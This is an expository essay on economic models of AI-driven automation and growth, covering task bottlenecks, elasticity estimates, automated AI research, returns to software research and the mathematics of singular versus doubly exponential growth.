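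Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Each task still done by people then gets 1 percent more labour, and 1 percent fewer human tasks hold output back. Together the two effects raise labour productivity by 2 percent a year, and output eventually grows at that rate for ever, even though A never improves. If people save 21 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital's share of income settles at one third. After 460 years people would do only 1 percent of the tasks they started with but would still earn about two thirds of all income, because nothing could be produced without them.

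This explains how automation could have gone on for so long without changing the growth rate. But in the same example, if machines took over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human tasks would shrink faster than investment could supply machines. Capital's share would go to 100 percent and the economy would grow by 16 percent a year, as in an AK model.

The example also assumes that machines never get better at tasks they already do, which is false of tractors and computers. If machines do improve, growth is steady only in a special case. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant, and find that growth accelerates. A stable labour share therefore does not guarantee stable growth. The researchers match recent American data more closely by alternating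 thirty-year periods of automation with thirty-year pauses, but a model with that many adjustable settings could fit many histories.

### What free tasks would add

With an elasticity of 0.5, output depends on tasks in the way that the average speed of a journey depends on the speed of each stage. If half the distance takes no time, the average speed doubles. Likewise, if tasks that previously made up half of costs become free and unlimited, output doubles, assuming the workers who did them stop producing anything. If those workers move to the remaining tasks instead, each of those tasks gets twice as much labour, and output quadruples. If the free tasks made up 90 percent of costs, output rises tenfold without the move and a hundredfold with it.

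In general, if tasks that make up a share s of costs become free and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks, and by (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) when all the workers in the freed tasks move to the remaining ones. The second formula applies to an economy in which labour initially did all the tasks.

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
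|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With the same production function and the same elasticity, infinite productivity in half the economy might only double output, while automating 90 percent of it might make people a hundred times richer. A sceptic who cites the first result and an optimist who cites the second could therefore be using the same model. Their disagreement would be about how many tasks machines can take over, how quickly, and what the displaced workers do next. The speed of the increase matters as much as its size. A hundredfold increase means growth of 26 percent a year if it takes twenty years, but less than 5 percent a year if it takes a century. The increase eventually ends as long as any task still needs people.

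Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the formula that assumes workers don't move between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, and with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. They assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for half of labour income and a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of this work free would raise output by less than 20 percent.

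That figure is correct for the question posed, but it is not a forecast, because the calculation leaves half the workforce idle. If the former office workers took up the remaining human jobs, output would rise by 48 percent. If investment then restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would reach 2.7 times its original level. Retraining accountants as electricians and nurses would take years, and some would never make the change, so the low figure is probably closer to the truth for the first decade, though much too pessimistic for the long run.

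### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like as it approached a singularity, a term he uses loosely for growth above 20 percent a year. In his model, such growth requires an elasticity of substitution above one between information capital (computers, software and the like) and other inputs. With an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 percent a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years, and capital's share of income passes 80 percent at about the time growth passes 20 percent. He then looked for early signs of this pattern in American data up to about 2015.

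| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s, 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Ever faster rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
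| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Slow rise, but a recent fall for computers themselves | Weakly positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad rise | Negative |

Three tests therefore failed and one was ambiguous. Even the two positive trends would take about a century to reach the levels in the simulation. A separate test on consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929 showed a mild cost disease. Categories with falling prices slowly lost share of total spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

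Later data show much the same pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business, capital's share of income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2120. Computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now far more powerful and common.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no gradual singularity was under way by 2015, but much weaker evidence about a sudden one. Hanson, replying in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, observes that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes from a slow shift in shares, which is what the tests can detect. In Hanson's model, shares stay constant until machine workers become competitive, so an economist running the tests a year before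 that would find nothing.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has contributed to past growth and then project that contribution forward. Within each task in their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because the two cost the same at the moment of switching. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, whereas the worker would have improved little.

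They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. In the computer industry, the gap since 1987 has been at least 9.5 points a year. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had improved just as fast, the private sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (growth that more capital and labour do not explain).

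These results depend on knowing how many tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". In their robustness checks, halving the estimated pace of automation shrinks the minimum gap from 3.6 points to 0.1.

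To simulate the future, they add an idea production function in which research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. When the number of existing ideas doubles, the same research effort adds a quarter as many new ones. They assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, firms invest 20 percent of output, and people get better at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year. They chose the last figure by introspection. They run the model twice, once with machines improving at the private-sector pace and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry.

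At the private-sector pace, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. At the computer-industry pace, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year. In the private-sector version, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth rates whether some tasks would always need people. In May 2026, Jones presented updated simulations in which growth in the computer-industry version is somewhat faster, reaching 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates Jones's 13 percent to 2040 and forecasts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that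 automation will arrive sooner than Jones assumes.

The slow version is less reassuring than its first decades suggest. Its long-run behaviour depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly output, ideas and automation reinforce one another. If Φ is below one, growth settles at

Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. In the private-sector version Φ is 0.95, so growth heads, very slowly, for 19 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is approximately

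(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and 3 percent is initial output growth. With x at 1.7 percent, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 raises Φ to 1.3, which is explosive. Halving x instead lowers Φ to about 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3 percent. So uncertainty in the measurements covers everything from stagnation to explosion.

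The slow start is more robust than the final outcome, but it depends on how fast tasks are assumed to be automated. Machines take over half of the remaining human tasks in 41 years at a rate of 1.7 percent a year, and in 17 years at the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent. Jones and Tonetti call the faster rate a break with the past, but it is still extrapolated from one industry's past. If AI could take over half the remaining tasks in five years, growth could be far faster for a while, even with the same weak links.

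### The case that bottlenecks are overrated

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built a model, *GATE* (2025), in which automation does proceed that quickly. The model connects investment in chips and AI software to the range of tasks that AI can do, and that range to output, investment and consumption. Its default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, so it has bottlenecks too. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, nevertheless conclude from its simulations that Baumol effects are overrated. In the simulations, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them.

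Potlogea and Ho then tried to lower the model's predicted growth by adding uncertainty among investors, benefits of AI research that developers cannot capture, and workers who never move to new tasks. With all three in place, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

These results are compatible with weak links. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 1.7-fold if workers stay in those tasks and 2.5-fold if they move to the remaining ones. That is enough for three to five years of 20 percent growth, after which growth would stop unless machines took over more tasks or investment added more capital. GATE produces high growth early because so much automation happens within a few years.

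The speed is also the least believable part. The default run predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when actual investment was a small fraction of that. GATE has no explicit delays in adopting technology and doesn't treat robots for physical work separately. It also leaves out general technical progress, which would make growth faster. The simulations show that a low elasticity cannot rule out a burst of very fast growth, but they give little reason to expect one by a particular date.

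Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and ask how strong each would have to be to rule it out. They argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments coordinated worldwide, kept restrictions in place for a long time and controlled many separate developers while the cost of training AI fell. They take this possibility seriously but are less persuaded by appeals to physical limits, which usually come without an estimate of how much growth the limits would allow.

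In their model, growth accelerates as long as the inputs that investment can expand, including AI workers, have a combined exponent above 0.68. Scarce inputs such as land and energy could therefore have an exponent of up to 0.32, well above the share of income that natural resources now earn, which is less than 5 percent. This margin depends on an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share of scarce inputs would climb from 5 to 32 percent once everything else had grown ninefold, which takes little more than eight years at 30 percent annual growth. A resource constraint that is mild today could therefore end a growth explosion within a decade, although technology that economised on energy and land would delay this.

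If AI workers cost twice the estimated $15,000, people would have to save 32 percent of their income, instead of 20 percent, to reach 30 percent growth without technical progress. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a preference for human-made goods would hold growth back once AI could flexibly do almost any work. Overall, they think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

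The formulas for free tasks give a comparable threshold for work that only people can do. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow 30 percent a year for a decade (almost 14-fold in all) while people still have to do up to 27 percent of tasks, provided that workers can move to those tasks. If they cannot move, the limit is 7 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limits are 16 percent if workers can move and 0.2 percent if they cannot. A single year of such growth would take much less automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and mobile workers, machines would have to take over about 12 percent of tasks within the year.

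### What would settle the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti defend their value of 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks partly with the large literature on the elasticity between capital and labour. They cite a 2022 survey that favours 0.3, as well as more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. When machines get cheaper, firms both use more machines in tasks they have already automated and automate new ones. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, so it should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. An elasticity between tasks above one therefore looks unlikely for the past, although Nordhaus read the earlier evidence as showing an elasticity indistinguishable from one.

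Their other evidence is the falling share of income that goes to computers, which they say is exactly what we should see if the elasticity is below one. The fall is consistent with that, but its size does not determine the elasticity. Suppose computing became 20 percent cheaper each year, relative to other things, for 25 years. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses, its share of income would have fallen from 4.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The actual share is 3.0 percent. Either computers took over many new tasks, or the elasticity is much closer to one. Past data on shares and prices cannot separate these explanations without a measure of how many tasks moved to computers, and the existing measure relies on a chatbot's reading of industrial history.

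Researchers could get better evidence by following particular tasks as their cost collapses. Software is a good candidate because AI is quickly making code cheap. If companies get far more code but not much more finished software, and their spending shifts to testing, design and customer support, the elasticity within that industry is low. If they deliver much more with the same amount of human checking, it is higher. Researchers would also need to record where displaced programmers go, because their movement accounts for the difference between doubling and quadrupling in the worked example. Radiology is a small existing example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

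Even a precise estimate from such cases might not apply to the end of the process, because the elasticity need not stay constant as machines become a thousand times more abundant. Firms may also redesign a product to avoid a slow task. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none means that pilots no longer limit output at all. Data on planes with one or two pilots could give a very accurate estimate of the elasticity without showing whether a plane can fly with none.

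## Machines that do research

Tasks that only people can do may hold back research as well as production. But unlike ordinary production, research can yield results that speed up further research. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each improvement adds to the capacity for making the next one. Progress then accelerates or fades depending on whether that capacity rises faster than new ideas get harder to find.

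### Why steady progress needs more researchers

Most models of automated research start from an idea production function that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how much technology improves each year. A is the current level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ allows for duplication. People who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, and they also have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of people increases progress by 52 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the whole economy set β at 3.

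Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers is fixed, A keeps rising and growth fades. An economy with β at 3 and 2 percent growth today would be growing by 0.5 percent in 50 years, with technology only 59 percent better than now. Growth stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which gives

g = λn/β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth of 2 percent needs 6 percent more researchers every year.

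A country can speed up progress for a while by moving people from factories to laboratories, but eventually it runs out of people to move. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) show this in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* for an economy that saves a fixed share of its output, as in Solow's model. The saving rate and the share of people in research affect the level of output, but its long-run growth rate depends only on population growth and the exponents in the model's equations.

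The historical record fits this account. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen substantially in a range of industries, so sustaining the same rate of progress took ever more effort. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips are still a favourable case, because density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent, so technology grew five times as fast as effort. In the economy as a whole, with β at 3, technology grows only a third as fast as research effort.

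### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose AI can do research as well as people can. The number of researchers becomes L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that each chip can do. (Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, made a similar step in 1985.) Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

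When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ. But the remaining problems are harder, which divides that growth rate by 2^β. With fixed compute, growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β.

The table compares three cases in which efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year. In the first, dA/dt = 0.5 A^1.2, and the solution is A = (1 − 0.1t)^−5. In the last, the exponent is 0.8 and the solution is A = (1 + 0.1t)^5.

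| Year | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 2 | 3.1 (63%) | 2.7 (50%) | 2.5 (42%) |
| 5 | 32 (100%) | 12 (50%) | 7.6 (33%) |
| 8 | 3,125 (250%) | 55 (50%) | 19 (28%) |
| 10 | infinite | 148 (50%) | 32 (25%) |

The first doubling takes 1.3 years in the accelerating case and 1.5 years in the slowing one, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after ten years, so the equation must stop describing anything real by then. Even in the slowing case, software becomes 32 times more efficient in a decade.

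The λ > β test also assumes that nobody buys more chips. If compute grows at a rate c and β is larger than λ, efficiency growth settles at λc/(β − λ), which is 2c with the last column's values. Compute growth of 30 percent a year would then sustain efficiency growth of 60 percent. Even with β larger than λ, automated research could still be much faster than human research for as long as companies kept adding chips.

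### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Companies can get more AI labour by improving their software, designing better chips, or earning more money to buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues model all three feedback loops at once. Their condition for acceleration is that a small increase in AI labour must lead to a larger one through the combined effect of these loops.

As a simplified case, suppose machines do a fraction f of the tasks that people now do in every sector, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. The return to research is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Suppose it is 1 for AI software, 5 for chips and one third for general technology. If AI labour increases by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent in each field, so software improves by f percent and chips by 5f percent. Once investment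 has caught up, output rises by 1.5f percent, with f coming from the extra work and, if labour earns two thirds of income, 0.5f from better technology. The extra income pays for 1.5f percent more chips. Altogether, AI labour increases by a further 7.5f percent, which is more than the original 1 percent if f is above about 0.13.

The full model gives the same threshold. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth becomes explosive if machines take over 13 percent of tasks in every sector, and that 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The 5 percent matters because, in the simplified case, fully automated software research contributes exactly 1 by itself, which is borderline, and the other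 sectors raise the total to about 1.3.

Chip research accounts for 5 of the 7.5 in the simplified case. If its return were 1 instead, the threshold would rise to 29 percent. The return of 5 describes decades of rapid chip progress and may no longer hold, since microprocessor prices fell more slowly after 2008. Assuming an elasticity of one matters even more, because it rules out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, extra AI workers add less and less, although Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough. As they also point out, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth, so the 13 percent figure is a poor guide to when that would happen.

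*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Davidson's research organisation, Forethought, gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology 65 percent and the production of more chips 80 percent. These odds are rough judgements based on qualitative argument. Their order is plausible because each additional chip adds capacity without anyone having to find a new idea, but chip factories take years to build, whereas software can change in weeks.

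### Estimates of the return to software research

Researchers can estimate λ/β, the return to research, without measuring λ and β separately. By the formula g = λn/β, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the return is above one, software efficiency more than doubles when research effort doubles, and fully automated research accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, with estimates of the return between 1 and 4.

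Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares several other estimates, along with a new one for the cost of running AI models.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
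| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models excludes a return below one. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The choice of data series determines whether the return exceeds one. If research staff grow about 2.4-fold a year, as they recently have at the leading AI companies, the return is 0.5 with the slowest estimate, 1.3 with a threefold improvement and 2.7 with the fastest estimate.

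Much software progress may also depend on chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. If progress has to work this way, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use, even with a million AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation. They suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because their employers were building larger systems, and might have found different methods if their stock of chips had been fixed. The historical data cannot separate the two explanations, because compute grew throughout the period.

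### Experiments, coordination and other limits

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Suppose labour and experimental compute each account for half the cost of research, and compute is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck. Even with an elasticity of 1, acceleration is harder to sustain than in the simple model. Only half of research effort grows with software efficiency, so the return has to exceed 2 instead of 1, and every central estimate in the table falls short. More efficient training methods could ease the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

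Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their results ranged from almost no substitution to easy substitution, in large part because nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, AI labour can partly make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing tests better. If an idea's value shows only at full scale, this helps much less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that training data could also be a limit.

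Even with plenty of chips, a large enough workforce might be limited by how much research can be done in parallel. Jones's function assumes that each doubling of researchers multiplies progress by the same 2^λ, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but someone would first have to invent them.

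Trammell therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, growth explodes later, and if it improves more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. No one has measured which case applies. Copies of one AI system can share code and results immediately, which should help, but they also tend to have the same blind spots. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) note in *Bridging Distant Ideas* that people may similarly converge on the same ideas when they use similar AI tools. A value of λ estimated from human laboratories could therefore be too high or too low for machines.

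Automated research might also produce only a short burst of progress. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, even a perfect version of the program would run only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with optimisation work like this, where it can check its results quickly, and less with inventing new designs. AI systems might also get much better at improving AI software without getting much better at other work.

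### Efficiency and capability

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given number of chips.

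If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back, as Aghion and colleagues had warned could happen when AI automates the production of ideas. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks, and total research effort can never exceed what the existing people and chips supply. A lasting acceleration with fixed chips and staff requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

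A 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is σ. The first condition slightly generalizes the earlier λ > β test.

Each condition can again be written as a return that must exceed one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 (both continuous rates), which gives the 1.07 in the table. The capability estimate uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, and it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60 percent of the remaining human work, and attributes a little under half of the trend to software.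 The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

That estimate looks too high. Combined with the contribution of growing compute, it implies that AI takes over 92 percent of the remaining human research work every year, which would leave less than a thousandth of it after three years. People at AI companies still do far more than that, so METR's well-defined tasks are probably easier to automate than research in general. But with the other inputs unchanged, the condition would hold even if software progress let AI take over only about 28 percent of the remaining human work each year.

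When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The model leaves out experimental compute, which makes an explosion look easier. It also gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than any human could, which may make an explosion look harder.

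### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

AI companies have published several measures of how much their own systems contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues collect those available up to July 2026.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, May | Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, April | Staff estimates of their productivity gain | About 4 times |
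| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times more |
| Anthropic, April | Research decisions on which its Mythos Preview model beat people | 64%, against 50% for 2025 models |
| OpenAI, July | Share of research compute used by AI for internal coding | 100 times higher than six months earlier |

These figures show that AI was doing a substantial part of the coding and some of the decision-making, but they don't measure its share of all research. An eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in discoveries, because if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster. OpenAI's hundredfold rise must have started from less than 1 percent of its research compute. People can also misjudge their own productivity, and a METR study of experienced programmers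 in early 2025 found that AI tools had slowed them down. On AI research benchmarks, models from the spring of 2026 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. Both companies have released stronger models since.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the share directly. According to Tadepalli, its staff sorted the company's model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks people still do or estimate how soon AI might take them over.

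Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity figures to test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for progress to sustain itself, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if research productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as the staff estimates suggest, it rose only about 9 percent per point.

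The average gain per point is probably an overestimate, because staff may exaggerate and labour is only part of research effort. But the gain per point could have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the gain would have been about 17 percent per point, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

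A test of one company might also miss feedback across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that learn from one another's improvements. The group's progress can become self-amplifying even when no member's progress would do so alone.

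## Fast growth without a singularity

In models of AI that improves AI, accelerating growth usually reaches infinity within a few years or decades. Ord argues that this result comes largely from the choice of equation and the assumption that improvements take effect instantly.

### Why the usual equation ends in infinity

The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A measures the ability or efficiency of AI, k sets the pace, and r measures how strongly existing A helps to produce more. (In Jones's equation with AI researchers, r is 1 + λ − β.) If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last by a constant factor. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 1.3 years, infinitely many doublings take 1.3 / (1 − 0.87) = 10 years.

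In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that lowering r only postpones the singularity. If k and the starting value of A are both 1, the singularity comes at time 2 when r is 1.5 and at time 1,000 when r is 1.001. In this family of equations, all super-exponential growth therefore reaches infinity in finite time.

Under a slightly different equation, dA/dt = A log A, growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite in finite time. The growth rate is log A, which doubles only when A is squared. If A starts at 2 and takes a year to reach 4, it takes another year to reach 16 and another to reach 256, and after ten years it has 309 digits. The time needed for the nth doubling of A shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so A cannot double infinitely many times in a finite period.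 This pattern is called doubly exponential growth. An economy whose growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year also grows doubly exponentially.

Ord gives a general test for equations of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value A₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if f stays positive and this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The integral is infinite when f(A) = A log A but finite when f(A) = A(log A)².

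Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion and colleagues, call a growth rate that rises without bound a Type I growth explosion and infinite output in finite time a Type II explosion. Few equations of this form produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, and Ord admits that harder ideas or duplicated research could easily push a process out of that narrow range. A population of A researchers would fall within it if each contributed in proportion to log A because they benefit slightly from one another's work.

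The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth is singular. Suppose an AI measure A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would rise about three-trillion-fold in two years without approaching a singularity.

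### One trip around the feedback loop

In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, somebody must first train a new model, test it or build the chips. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time for one trip around the feedback loop, from one AI system to its better replacement.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. But if the same gains arrive in yearly steps, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. A singularity is still impossible if projects overlap. If every improvement takes at least three months to start helping, progress over the next three months depends only on existing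 systems, whose abilities are finite.

Ord's theorem covers generation times that change. Let T_n be the duration of the nth trip and ΔA_n the gain from it. A has a singularity if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

Infinitely many trips must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without bound. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Meeting one by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

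Ord gives an example in which a process without a singularity is, for practical purposes, more explosive than one with a singularity. In the first process, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second is singular, going to infinity after about 100 years. But if both start at 1, the first reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years, when the second is at about 3. The second takes more than 13 years to reach 15.

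### Solomonoff's and Moravec's speed-up models

Ord illustrates the Zeno condition with a simplified version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems that run on those computers then take over the research. Their first doubling takes 2 years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

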